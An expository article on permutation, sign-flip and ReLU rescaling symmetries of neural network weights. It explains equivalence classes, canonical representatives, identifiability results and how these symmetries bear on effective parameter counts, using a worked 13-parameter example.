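# Permutation and scaling symmetries of neural network weights, and whether removing them reduces the effective number of parameters

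## What it means for two sets of weights to be the same network

An artificial neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. These numbers determine its output for each input, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. Many different settings of the numbers give exactly the same output on every possible input. One reason is that the neurons inside a network have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with all their connections rearranges the weights but leaves the output the same. In networks with the widely used ReLU activation, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. These changes are called parameter symmetries. Because of them, the number of weights, the usual measure of a network's size, overstates how many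 separate facts the weights contain about the function. How far it overstates this, and whether treating equivalent settings as one lowers the number, depends on what the number is meant to count.

### Layers, channels and the parameter count

A fully connected network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by its own weight, adds up the products and a bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum. The output layer usually does the same without the activation.

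Two activations matter most for the theory of symmetries. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c, so ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t). Tanh does not scale this way, since tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, but it satisfies tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), which ReLU does not. Each of these identities produces a symmetry of the weights.

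The parameter count S is the total number of weights and biases. If the input has d₀ numbers and the hidden layers have widths d₁, …, d_L, hidden layer l has d_l·d_{l−1} weights and d_l biases, and a single output adds d_L weights and one bias.

A convolutional layer, the standard component of image-recognition networks, slides small windows of weights, called filters, across a grid of numbers. Each filter computes one number at each position, using the same weights and bias throughout, and the resulting grid of outputs is called a channel. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, because of this sharing, one can reorder or rescale only entire channels, not single positions within them. For example, a layer with eight 3 × 3 filters, applied to a 28 × 28 grey-scale image padded at the edges to keep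 the grid the same size, produces 6,272 numbers from 80 parameters but has only eight channels to reorder or rescale.

The realization map sends each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Two settings with the same image under this map are the same network for every purpose that involves only inputs and outputs. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, describe the map's geometry as governing when two weight settings give different predictors.

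### A network with 13 parameters

A small case makes this concrete. Take a ReLU network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron has two incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight, and the output has a bias of its own, so S = 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. Let the network compute

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 4·ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 1.

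At the input (2, 1), the three sums inside the ReLUs are 3, 4 and −2. The ReLU sets the −2 to zero, so the output is 2·3 − 4 + 0 + 1 = 3. The table shows these weights and two other settings, listing each neuron's two incoming weights and bias, then an arrow and its outgoing weight. One of the other settings swaps the first two neurons, and the other doubles the first neuron's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weight.

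| Setting | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output bias | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2, −1) → 2 | (3, −1, −1) → −1 | (−2, 1, 1) → 4 | 1 | 6 − 4 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 swapped | (3, −1, −1) → −1 | (1, 2, −1) → 2 | (−2, 1, 1) → 4 | 1 | −4 + 6 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled by 2 | (2, 4, −2) → 1 | (3, −1, −1) → −1 | (−2, 1, 1) → 4 | 1 | 6 − 4 + 0 + 1 = 3 |

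The algebra shows that the two networks agree at every input, which a check at one input could not. The swap only changes the order of terms in a sum. The rescaling preserves the output because ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), so halving the outgoing weight cancels the factor of two. If tanh replaced ReLU, the swap would still preserve the output, but the rescaling would not.

The same argument holds for any other starting weights, as the definition of a parameter symmetry requires. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a map from weight settings to weight settings that preserves the function for all inputs and all parameters. Under looser definitions, a change of weights may preserve only the training loss (the measure of how badly the network fits its training data), or only the outputs on a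 particular batch of data. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), treats these as separate kinds of symmetry. A network can have many more symmetries of the looser kinds, because they allow its outputs to change on inputs outside the batch.

### Equivalence classes and the quotient

Applying swaps and rescalings one after another, in any order, always gives another change that preserves the function. Doing nothing also preserves it, and every swap and rescaling is reversible, so these changes form a group. Two weight settings are equivalent if a change in the group turns one into the other. Every setting is equivalent to itself, because doing nothing is in the group. If a change turns A into B, reversing it turns B into A. If one change turns A into B and another turns B into C, applying both turns A into C. Every setting therefore belongs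 to exactly one equivalence class, or orbit, which contains all the settings that the symmetries can turn it into. The three rows of the table belong to the same class.

The quotient is the space in which each class counts as a single point. To work with it on a computer, one usually represents each class by one member, the canonical representative, chosen by a fixed rule. For the 13-parameter network, one could rescale every neuron until its outgoing weight is +1 or −1, then list the neurons in ascending order of their first incoming weight. All three rows of the table then become the same list: (−8, 4, 4) → 1, then (2, 4, −2) → 1, then (3, −1, −1) → −1, with output bias 1. At the input (2, 1) this gives 0 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, as before. The rule must be extended to handle ties and neurons whose outgoing weight is zero, since rescaling cannot bring a zero weight to ±1.

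Authors define the equivalence classes in two ways. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) counts two weight settings as equivalent whenever they produce the same input-output mapping. Grillo and Montúfar count them as equivalent only if reordering and positive rescaling connect them, and call a setting identifiable when both definitions give the same class. Zhao and colleagues give an example where the classes differ, a single neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, its output is always zero whether b is 0 or −1, but no positive factor turns 0 into −1. The survey elsewhere describes the quotient as a space where each point represents a unique function. That holds at identifiable settings, but at settings like these several points share a function, so the quotient under the narrower definition may still contain some redundancy.

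### Copies and curves

In the running example, the space of weights has 13 dimensions, one for each parameter, and each row of the table is a point in it. The set of points reached by swapping has a different shape from the set reached by rescaling.

Swapping two neurons moves the weights to a point some distance away, and no setting on the straight line between the two points is equivalent to them. Halfway along that line, the first two neurons become identical, each with incoming weights 2 and 0.5, bias −1 and outgoing weight 0.5. The output at (2, 1) is then 4.5 instead of 3. Reordering three neurons gives 3! = 6 isolated equivalent points, including the original, so this symmetry is called finite, or discrete.

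Rescaling is continuous, since the factor can be any c > 0, not just 2. As c varies, the first neuron's four numbers (c, 2c, −c, 2/c) trace out a curve along which the function never changes. The other two neurons have their own independent factors, so the equivalent settings fill a three-dimensional surface. With the swaps included, the full class consists of six separate copies of that surface. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* presents a similar picture, many permuted copies of one continuous set, as a hunch. The hunch is correct for the classes that reordering and rescaling generate. Deng and colleagues write those classes in this form for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (in residual networks, some layers add their input back to their output).

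Only a continuous symmetry can lower the dimension of a space. The dimension is the number of coordinates needed to tell a point from its neighbours, and a finite symmetry doesn't merge a typical point with its neighbours. For example, if we treat each number and its negative as the same point, the number line folds into a half-line, which still needs one coordinate. Rotation, by contrast, is a continuous symmetry. If we treat two points in a plane as the same whenever a rotation about the centre carries one to the other, each circle around the centre becomes a single point. Only the distance from the centre still distinguishes points, so the dimension drops from two to one.

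In the running example, requiring the neurons to be in ascending order of their first incoming weight confines the search to a sixth of the space, but describing a point in that sixth still takes 13 numbers. Fixing the scale of each neuron removes one number per neuron, which leaves 10. These are the nine incoming weights and biases and the one output bias in the canonical list above. The list also contains three signs, which aren't counted because they cannot vary continuously.

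### Four meanings of "effective parameter count"

"Effective number of parameters" has at least four meanings in this literature, so whether 10 is the right answer depends on which one is meant.

The effective number of parameters can mean the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights changes the function, which Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) named the functional dimension in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*. It can mean statistical capacity, the richness of the family of functions the architecture can compute, which affects how many examples one needs to learn reliably. One measure of capacity is the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the family lies within a distance ε of one of them. It can mean the number of parameters that the data determine, which Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020)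 estimated in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* from how sharply the training loss curves in different directions around the trained weights. It can also mean bits of storage, the length of the shortest description from which one could rebuild the network to the accuracy needed. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this sense to connect a network's complexity to how far one can compress it.

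The same symmetry affects these quantities differently. The six orderings of the hidden neurons do not reduce the number of independent directions. Deng and colleagues note that the number of permutations cannot be found from such a local measurement, because it concerns relations between distant points. The orderings do divide their bound on the covering number by six, and they can save at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of storage. Fixing the scales has a larger effect on all three quantities. It removes three of the 13 coordinates and lowers the power of 1/ε in the upper bound on the covering number from 13 to 10. In a file that uses 32 bits per parameter, it also saves 93 of 416 bits, since only the sign of each outgoing weight has to be stored.

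The data also limit how many independent directions can be detected, whatever the symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues call the number of independent directions visible on a given set of inputs the batch functional dimension. It cannot exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. For the 13-parameter network at only four inputs, this bound is four, so at least six of the ten directions cannot be detected from the outputs at those inputs.

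Counting parameters from curvature is further complicated because curvature can differ between weight settings that compute the same function. In the original setting, at the input (2, 1), the output changes by 3 per unit change in the first neuron's outgoing weight and by 2 per unit change in its bias. After the rescaling, these rates are 6 and 1, although the function is the same. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that their measure changes under ReLU rescaling, so they compare only models with the same parameterization.

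The four meanings also describe different objects. Capacity is a property of a whole architecture, while the number of determined parameters describes one trained network and one data set. Functional dimension describes a particular weight setting and can vary within an architecture. Grigsby and colleagues found weight settings of a seven-parameter ReLU network where the functional dimension is five and others where it is two.

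Forming the quotient does not change the set of functions a network can compute, because the canonical representative of each class is itself a weight setting and computes the same function as every other setting in the class. The quotient only relabels the settings. Lim and colleagues instead altered the network to prevent symmetries by freezing some weights at fixed values, which produces a new architecture with its own set of functions. Functional dimension and the covering number describe functions, so relabelling the weights cannot reduce them. The 13-parameter network never had more than ten independent directions, and the symmetries explain why. The size of a file depends on how the weights are written down, so a better choice of labels can reduce it.

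## Swapping neurons and flipping signs

The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is a label that one can change freely. In larger networks it helps to write the change with matrices. Collect a layer's incoming weights in a matrix W₁ with one row per neuron, its biases in a vector b₁ and its outgoing weights in a matrix W₂ with one column per neuron. A network with one hidden layer and activation σ computes

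f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

### Reordering layers and channels

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ puts them back, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. Reordering the hidden neurons means replacing

W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ.

The new network computes W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂. As Deng and colleagues show, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), because applying one function to every entry and then reordering gives the same result as reordering first. P therefore moves outside the activation and cancels with Pᵀ. The argument only requires that every neuron in the layer use the same σ. In the running example, swapping the first two neurons exchanges the first two rows of W₁ and turns the outgoing weights (2, −1, 4) into (−1, 2, 4).

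In a deeper network, each hidden layer l has its own permutation P_l. The rows of W_l follow the order of layer l and its columns follow the order of layer l−1, so W_l becomes P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) uses this rule for many kinds of networks. The inputs and outputs keep their order because each position has a meaning, such as a particular pixel. The hidden layers can be reordered independently, so the number of permutations is G = d₁! × d₂! × … × d_L!.

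For a convolution, the weights at each position u of the filter window form a matrix K(u) from input channels to output channels. Reordering the channels between two layers replaces K₁(u) by PK₁(u) and K₂(u) by K₂(u)Pᵀ, with the same P at every u. The positions in the window can't be reordered, because a weight moved from the left to the right would multiply a different number. Since only whole channels can move, the layer with eight 3 × 3 filters has 8! = 40,320 orderings, however large the image.

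Residual networks have fewer orderings because some of their layers can't be permuted independently. When a layer's output is added to its input, channel 5 of one must line up with channel 5 of the other, so all layers that add to the same running sum share one permutation. Kozyra and Bronstein wrote a program that identifies these layers from a network's code. For ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11.7 million parameters and 20 convolutions, it finds 12 independent permutations, three for each of the widths 64, 128, 256 and 512. The number of orderings, G, is therefore about 3 × 10^5934.

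### Sign flips

An activation is odd if σ(−t) = −σ(t). If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of a neuron with an odd activation by −1, its output changes sign, and multiplying its outgoing weights by −1 cancels the change. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) derives this symmetry for tanh from the identity a·tanh(z) = −a·tanh(−z), and *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that it also holds for sine and other odd functions.

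Suppose the running example used tanh. Flipping every sign in its first neuron, (1, 2, −1) → 2, would give (−1, −2, 1) → −2. At the input (2, 1), the sum inside the activation changes from 3 to −3, but the neuron still contributes 2·tanh(3) ≈ 1.99 to the output. With ReLU, the same flip would reduce the contribution from 6 to 0.

The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), another S-shaped activation, isn't odd, but it satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). A sign flip therefore also works for it if we add the neuron's old outgoing weights to the next layer's biases.

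Each tanh neuron can keep its sign or flip it, so a tanh network with n hidden neurons in total has 2ⁿ × G combinations of flips and reorderings, where G is the number of reorderings. Flipping the first neuron and then swapping it with the second gives a different result from swapping them and then flipping whichever neuron is now first. But any sequence of flips and swaps is equivalent to one reordering followed by one set of flips, so the count is a product. In a single layer, three neurons have 6 equivalent arrangements with ReLU, before any rescaling, and 8 × 6 = 48 with tanh, while ten tanh neurons have about 3.7 billion.

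### How far the function determines the weights

Robert Hecht-Nielsen began the search for such symmetries in 1990, according to Farrugia-Roberts (2023), *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. In *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) identified the group of swaps and flips for tanh networks as a product of Weyl groups, which are finite groups generated by reflections.

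Swapping two neurons in a layer reflects the space of that layer's biases in the plane where the two biases are equal, and flipping a neuron's signs reflects it in the plane where that neuron's bias is zero. These planes cut the space into identical wedges. One of them, 0 ≤ b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ b_n, contains at least one arrangement of every network. Chen and colleagues derived simple equations for such minimal search regions and found that these regions fill only a tiny fraction of the weight space. They also showed that all the copies of a best setting of the weights lie on one sphere, since swaps and flips leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged. In the running example, that sum is 45 for all 48 copies.

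Chen and colleagues also proved that no other analytic change of the weights (one that power series describe) preserves the function of every tanh network. Their result leaves open whether two particular settings could compute the same function by coincidence. Héctor Sussmann answered this question in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer. A setting is irreducible if every neuron has at least one non-zero incoming weight and at least one non-zero outgoing weight, and no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, with or without a flip. Sussmann proved that two irreducible settings compute the same function only if swaps and flips turn one into the other. An irreducible network cannot compute its function with fewer neurons.

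The main idea of a proof is to subtract one network from the other. If the two agree everywhere, the difference is a sum of tanh terms and a constant that is zero for every input. Tanh functions whose incoming weights and biases differ by more than an overall sign are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere unless all the coefficients are zero. Each term of the first network must therefore cancel against a term of the second with the same incoming weights and bias, up to sign. This pairs off the neurons, so the second network is the first with its neurons reordered and possibly some signs flipped.

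*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) proved a similar theorem for deeper tanh networks by letting the input take complex values. A first-layer neuron's output then becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, whose spacing and position depend on the neuron's weight and bias. Around each of these points cluster infinitely many points where the second-layer neurons' outputs become infinite, and the pattern repeats in later layers. In principle, one can use this pattern to recover the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to swaps and flips.

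The proof needs stronger conditions than Sussmann's. All weights must be non-zero, the biases in each layer must be non-zero with different absolute values, and the ratios of weights leaving a neuron must avoid certain fractions. Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions. The running example does not, because its biases of −1, −1 and 1 have the same absolute value. It is still irreducible, and Sussmann's theorem covers it. Fefferman and Markel themselves called for weaker conditions.

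Later work considered other activations. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterized equivalent weights in networks with one hidden layer for a much wider range of activations. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, studied the question for other S-shaped functions. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) treats networks without biases whose activation is a typical polynomial of high enough degree. In these networks, the function determines the weights up to reordering of neurons, unless a neuron is inactive or duplicates another. Sign flips are not a symmetry here because a typical polynomial is not odd.

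All these theorems assume we know the function at every input. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) shows that a finite set of typical inputs determines a regular tanh network up to swaps and flips, if the outputs are exact.

### Building the quotient by sorting

The wedge offers a way to choose a canonical representative. Farrugia-Roberts describes a 1997 algorithm by Rüger and Ossen that flips the signs of each neuron that has a negative bias, then sorts each layer by bias. Many modern layers have no biases, so *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) sorts neurons by their first parameter instead. In a deep network, this sorting has to proceed from the input upwards, because reordering one layer changes which weight comes first in the next. When sorting by bias, one can take the layers in any order, because reordering one layer doesn't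 change the biases in the others.

In the running example with tanh, the bias rule turns the three neurons into (−1, −2, 1) → −2, (−3, 1, 1) → 1 and (−2, 1, 1) → 4. All three biases are now 1, so sorting by bias alone doesn't determine the order. Breaking the tie by the first incoming weight, from smallest to largest, gives (−3, 1, 1) → 1, then (−2, 1, 1) → 4, then (−1, −2, 1) → −2.

Further tie-breaking cannot resolve every case. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, with outgoing weights 1 and 3. Only the sum of the outgoing weights affects the function, so weights of 2 and 2 would give the same function, but sorting cannot turn one pair into the other. Farrugia-Roberts dealt with this by removing redundancy before flipping and sorting. The table lists the four cases for one hidden layer of tanh neurons.

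| Redundancy | What can vary without changing the function | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's outgoing weights are zero | Its incoming weights and bias | Set them to zero |
| A neuron's incoming weights are zero, so its output is constant | The split of the constant between the neuron and the output bias | Move it all to the output bias and zero the neuron |
| Two neurons have equal incoming weights and biases | The split of their outgoing weights, with a fixed sum | Give the sum to one and zero the other |
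| Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases | Their outgoing weights, with a fixed difference | Give the difference to one and zero the other |

After these repairs, two weight settings compute the same function exactly when flipping the signs of each remaining neuron and sorting the neurons with tie-breaks gives the same list for both.

Redundancy also changes the shape of the set of equivalent settings. At an irreducible setting of a tanh network with one hidden layer, the 2ⁿ × n! copies are isolated points. If one neuron is spare, the copies belong to a single connected set. A neuron whose outgoing weights are zero can take on any incoming weights without changing the function, so it can copy those of another neuron. The outgoing weights can then shift gradually from the original to the copy, leaving the original spare. Repeating this moves neurons around like tiles in a sliding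 puzzle while the function stays the same. Farrugia-Roberts proved that when at least half the neurons are spare, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings.

Exactly redundant weight settings have zero volume in weight space, so a random draw will practically never produce one. Farrugia-Roberts cautions that training does not draw weights at random and may favour redundant settings because they are simple.

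### Jumps in the canonical representative

Even without redundancy, sorting can also turn a small change in the weights into a large change in the sorted list. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 5) and (1.001, −5) and are sorted by the first weight. If the 1.001 falls to 0.999, the neurons change places, and this change of 0.002 moves the sorted list by a Euclidean distance of more than 14.

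Sorting single numbers is continuous, but Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no continuous rule can put two or more vectors in a standard order when each vector has two or more numbers. They were studying data points, but the result also applies to the neurons of a hidden layer, which are vectors in no particular order, so a cleverer sorting rule would not remove the discontinuity.

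If two neurons are drawn as dots in a plane and rotated half a turn around their midpoint, they trade places, but the unordered pair stays the same. A continuous rule for ordering the neurons must keep the same dot first throughout the rotation, so it ends with the opposite order for the same pair. Sign flips have the same problem, because half a turn takes a vector w to −w. An ordinary hidden layer therefore cannot have canonical versions that stay close whenever the weights are close, which is the hope in *Symmetries of Neural Networks*.

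The jumps are worst where many neurons tie. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) locates the severe discontinuities of dictionary-order sorting at lists whose first coordinates all agree. The running example is at such a point under the bias rule, so raising or lowering one bias by a thousandth can send that neuron to either end of the list.

These jumps come from choosing a representative of each class, and the quotient itself has none. One can define the distance between two classes as the smallest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. With a single hidden layer, finding this distance means matching the two networks' neurons with the least total mismatch, which standard algorithms do without trying all n! matchings. In deeper networks, the best matching in one layer depends on the matchings in neighbouring layers. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025)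 aligns every network to one reference network, but notes that available alignment methods remove the permutation symmetry only approximately.

### A smooth space of tanh networks

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the quotient is well behaved once the redundant settings are removed. In *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) proved that the functions of irreducible networks with d inputs, n hidden neurons and d′ outputs form a smooth manifold. This means that a fixed number of coordinates smoothly label the points near any given point, as latitude and longitude do on most of the globe. That number is nd + n + nd′ + d′, the full parameter count S. For the running example with tanh, it is 6 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 13.

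The theorem compares functions on any bounded open region of inputs, and the proof combines three facts. By Sussmann's uniqueness theorem, each function corresponds to exactly one class. At an irreducible setting, every direction of small change in the weights changes the function to first order. The remaining fact, that nearby functions have nearby classes, was the hardest to prove, and it fails for networks in general. Consider two neurons that together compute

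(tanh((1 + h)t) − tanh(t)) / h.

As h shrinks, the function approaches t·(1 − tanh²(t)), while the outgoing weights 1/h and −1/h grow without limit. Bioli and colleagues showed that the weights stay bounded when the limit is an irreducible network with the same number of neurons.

Restricting the quotient to irreducible parameter settings also keeps it smooth. The folded number line has an end at zero because zero is the only number that equals its own negative. In a tanh network, the corresponding points are the settings that some swap or flip leaves unchanged. These are all reducible, so the restriction excludes them.

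The manifold can still be disconnected. With one input and one output, a sign flip preserves the sign of a neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight, and this product can change sign only if one of the weights passes through zero. The number of neurons with a positive product therefore stays fixed along any path. That number can be anything from 0 to n, so the manifold has n + 1 separate pieces. With two or more inputs or outputs, a weight vector can go around zero instead of passing through it, so the manifold is connected.

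The result also holds for the logistic function, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. ReLU networks need a different analysis because their rescalings form continuous families.

### Dimension and volume

If every weight ranges from −B to B, the possible settings fill an S-dimensional cube. Each swap or flip maps the cube onto itself and preserves volume. A region containing a representative of every class can therefore be as small as 1/G of the cube's volume, or 1/(2ⁿ × G) with tanh. In the running example, these fractions are 1/6 and 1/48.

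An exhaustive search over a grid of settings would become shorter by that factor. Random search would not become faster, because each region contains the same proportion of good settings as the whole cube. The symmetries copy bad settings as often as good ones, which also weakens an explanation that *Symmetries of Neural Networks* attributes to both Chen and colleagues and Kurková and Kainen. In that explanation, the immense number of copies of the best setting helps training from different starting points reach similar results.

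The factor is also small when spread over all the weights. A layer of 128 tanh neurons that receives 784 pixel values and feeds one output has S = 100,609. Reordering divides the volume by 128!, about 3.86 × 10^215, and flips raise the factor to about 1.3 × 10^254. Narrowing the range of every weight by about 0.6% would shrink the cube by the same factor. The logarithm of G, which also limits how many bits reordering can save in storage, grows only a little faster than the number of neurons, while S grows with the number of connections. Specifying a setting within the smaller region still takes all 100,609 numbers.

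## Rescaling neurons and channels in ReLU networks

Removing the rescaling symmetry, unlike removing the permutation symmetry, lowers the number of coordinates, but only for activations without a built-in scale. ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any c > 0 because z and cz have the same sign. The same identity holds for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small fixed slope instead of zeroing them. The identity fails for negative c, so the scaling factors must be positive.

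### One free direction per neuron

Let D be a diagonal matrix with a positive factor c_j for each hidden neuron j. Positive scaling replaces W₁ by DW₁, b₁ by Db₁ and W₂ by W₂D⁻¹. Since σ(Dz) = Dσ(z), D cancels with D⁻¹, just as P cancels with Pᵀ. In a deeper network, each hidden layer l has its own D_l, and W_l becomes D_l W_l D_{l−1}⁻¹. The weight from neuron i to neuron j is therefore multiplied by c_j/c_i, and the bias of neuron j by c_j. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the name "ReLU scale orbit" for the set of all parameter settings reachable this way.

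*Flat oceans* (2026) differentiates the rescaling at c = 1 to find the direction in which the weights start to move. The first neuron of the running example becomes (c, 2c, −c) → 2/c, so its direction is (1, 2, −1) → −2. At the input (2, 1), the output changes by 4, 2, 2 and 3 per unit change in the neuron's four parameters, in that order. The output's rate of change along this direction is therefore 4·1 + 2·2 + 2·(−1) + 3·(−2) = 0.

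If no weight or bias is zero, each can be written as a sign and the logarithm of its absolute value. Scaling a neuron by c then adds log c to the logarithms of its incoming weights and bias, subtracts log c from those of its outgoing weights, and leaves the signs unchanged. A network with H hidden neurons has H such shifts, which are independent because each changes the bias of a neuron that no other shift changes. In these coordinates, each set of rescaled settings is an H-dimensional plane, and all the planes are parallel. Treating each plane as one point leaves S − H coordinates, or 13 − 3 = 10 in the running example. Deng and colleagues also found exactly S − H independent directions in every ReLU network they measured.

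### Channels, pooling and residual blocks

A convolutional layer has one free scaling factor per channel, whatever the size of the image. Multiplying a filter and its bias by c multiplies its entire output channel by c, and dividing every next-layer weight applied to that channel by c cancels the change.

Many convolutional networks also contain pooling layers, which shrink the grid by replacing each small block of numbers with its average or its maximum. Multiplying a channel by a positive factor multiplies either result by the same factor. Pooling that compares different channels is an exception, because unequal factors could change which channel has the larger value. *Symmetry-invariant optimization in deep networks* (2015) analyses a network with eight filters per layer that keeps the larger of each pair of features. Each pair must share a factor, so the eight filters have only four free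 factors.

A residual block adds its input h back to the result of two convolutions:

h + σ(K₂ ⋆ σ(K₁ ⋆ h + b₁) + b₂),

where ⋆ stands for convolution. The inner channels, between K₁ and K₂, behave like those of an ordinary layer. The output channels don't. They must share the factors of the input channels, just as they share their order, because scaling only the second convolution's output would leave the added h at its old size. The factors are therefore the same along the whole chain of blocks, back to the layer that first produced those channels. Deng and colleagues accordingly define H as the number of channels in ordinary layers plus the number of inner channels in residual blocks.

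One of their networks has a first convolution with 8 channels, followed by three residual blocks with 8, 12 and 8 inner channels. It has 60 hidden channels in all, but the 24 block outputs share the first convolution's scaling factors, so H = 8 + 8 + 12 + 8 = 36. The network has S = 4,173 parameters, so the quotient has 4,173 − 36 = 4,137 dimensions.

### Activations with a built-in scale

HardTanh, ρ(t) = max(−1, min(t, 1)), leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces any number outside that range with the nearer endpoint. Consider a neuron that computes ρ(x), with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. If we double the incoming weight and halve the outgoing one, it computes ρ(2x)/2. At x = 0.3 both versions give 0.3. At x = 0.8 the original gives 0.8 but the rescaled version gives 0.5, because 2x = 1.6 is clipped to 1. The rescaling changes the distance in x between the function's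 two bends, here from 2 to 1.

If the inputs reach only one of the bends, a modified scaling still works. Near the upper bend, ρ(t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t), so one can scale the distance from 1 instead of the distance from 0. For x ≥ 1/2, the neuron ρ(2x − 1)/2 + 1/2 computes the same function as ρ(x). At x = 0.8 it gives 0.6/2 + 0.5 = 0.8. Deng and colleagues proved that networks whose sums all stay near a single bend have the smaller exponent S − H in the covering bound. In convolutional layers, scaling about 1 also requires a different padding value at the edges of the grid, because it changes a padded zero, which ordinary scaling leaves at zero.

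ReLU6, which cuts ReLU off at 6, has two bends and loses the symmetry for the same reason. Smooth activations such as tanh have no exact positive scaling either. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) showed in *Path-conditioned training* that rescaling approximately preserves the function for GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations similar to ReLU. The error is largest for sums near zero. For example, GELU(1) ≈ 0.84, so exact scaling would require GELU(2) ≈ 1.68, but the actual value is 1.95. Some activations, such as squared ReLU, keep the symmetry in another form. Squared ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = c²σ(z), so dividing the outgoing weights by c² instead of c restores the function, and each neuron still has one free direction.

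### Batch normalization

Many convolutional networks insert batch normalization between a convolution and its activation. This layer subtracts each channel's mean over the current training batch, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a learned shift β. Multiplying a filter and its bias by c > 0 also multiplies the channel's mean and standard deviation by c, so the normalized channel stays the same and the outgoing weights need no adjustment. The cancellation is slightly inexact because software adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) distinguishes this scale symmetry, which involves only incoming parameters, from the rescale symmetry of ReLU.

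A normalized ReLU channel has both. One factor scales the filter, and another multiplies γ and β while dividing the outgoing weights. Any bias in the filter is also redundant, since subtracting the mean removes it. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 channels shows the effect on the count:

| Version of the filter | Parameters | Free directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, no normalization | 576 + 1 = 577 | 1 | 576 |
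| Normalization, no bias | 576 + 2 = 578 | 2 | 576 |
| Normalization and bias | 576 + 3 = 579 | 3 | 576 |

Batch normalization thus adds as many free directions as parameters. In a residual network, it even gives a separate scaling factor to each filter whose output is added to the running sum. ResNet-18 has 2,880 ordinary scaling factors, one for each channel in its 12 independently permutable groups. Its 20 normalized convolutions have 4,800 output channels, and each channel's filter has its own factor. Together, these give 7,680 free directions, about 0.07% of the 11.7 million parameters.

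These counts apply during training. After training, a network normally uses stored averages instead of each batch's statistics, which turns batch normalization into a fixed multiplication and addition. Merging these into the filter and bias gives a network that again has only the ordinary rescaling factors.

### Three ways to fix the scale

The smallest distance between members of two classes is a sensible distance between the classes for swaps, but not for rescaling, where it can be zero even if the networks compute different functions. For example, a neuron with incoming weight c and outgoing weight 1/c computes ReLU(x), and one with weights c and 2/c computes 2·ReLU(x). These settings differ by 1/c, which approaches zero as c grows, so the distance between their classes is zero. Comparing networks therefore requires choosing a scale or finding quantities that rescaling doesn't change.

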